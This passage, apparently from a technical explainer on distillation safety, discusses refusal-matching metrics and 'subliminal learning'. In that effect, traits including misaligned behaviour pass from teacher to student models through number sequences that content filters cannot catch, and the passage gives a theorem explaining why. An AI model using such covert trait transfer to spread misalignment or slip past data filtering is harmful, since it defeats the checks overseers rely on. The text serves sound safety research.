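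This match was easier to achieve than most because the student and teacher had the same size and architecture, the student's weights were a fine-tuned version of the teacher's, and training used the teacher's probabilities. By contrast, the students of o1-mini came from other model families and learned from text alone. Two models with matching compliance rates may also fail on different requests. The original Gemma model complied with 49.9% of requests in the attacker's format, while a student repaired in that format complied with only 9.3%, so ROPD doesn't always reproduce the teacher's weaknesses.

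The average loss per token is a poor guide to this kind of match, because whether a model refuses depends on a few tokens. Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between a model and its instructed copy along 500 of the model's responses to harmful requests. It peaked within the first ten tokens and had declined by about the thirtieth. Suppose a teacher always refuses, its student complies 40% of the time, and the first token of a 1,000-token response determines which happens. If the two models otherwise agree, forward KL is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats for the whole response, or about 0.0005 nats per token, an average so low that the student would look like an excellent copy.

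### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They instructed a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

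A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which makes some models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had the teacher generate numbers and removed those with obvious negative associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers. Filtering the data for harmful content could not have prevented this, because the numbers contained none.

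The effect depended on the student and teacher starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. Training a Qwen student on numbers written by a GPT-4.1 teacher generally did not pass on the teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. If the teacher is one small gradient step from the shared starting weights, then a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's.

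The reasoning is easy to follow for KL divergence. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that training made to the teacher. For small differences, forward and reverse KL are both approximately

½ (θ₀ + Δ − θ)ᵀ F (θ₀ + Δ − θ)

where θ stands for the student's weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the output probabilities on the training inputs. Starting from θ₀, a gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by ηFΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

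η ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

because a Fisher matrix never makes this product negative. If Δ came from a gradient step that taught the teacher to prefer owls, then to first order the student's step also increases its preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the training inputs have nothing to do with owls. When the student starts from different weights, its step has no particular reason to overlap with Δ.

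Forward and reverse KL have the same second-order approximation, so neither prevents this kind of transfer. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect, so the effect sizes after full training on sampled text are known from experiments.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that trait transfer depends mostly on a small share of the tokens, the ones where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rephrasing the prompts often suppressed it.

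This form of transfer is less likely in ordinary distillation from a large model to a small one, because the two networks have different shapes and can't share starting weights. The three safety methods meet the condition of shared starting weights, because each uses a teacher and student that descend from the same model. The theorem applies to any trait, so this transfer can also help a student pick up safe behaviour that the training prompts don't cover.

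The shared origin is a possible danger for ROPD, because its teacher for ordinary tasks is the compromised model. Guo and colleagues replaced this teacher with one that had learned the same skill from clean data. In the chat format, the student's compliance rate was 2.4% with either teacher. In the plain format, it was 25.3% with the clean teacher and 20.1% with the compromised one. The compromised teacher therefore did no visible extra harm. This is a weak test of subliminal learning, though, because the student already had the harmful trait when training began and another teacher was training it to refuse.
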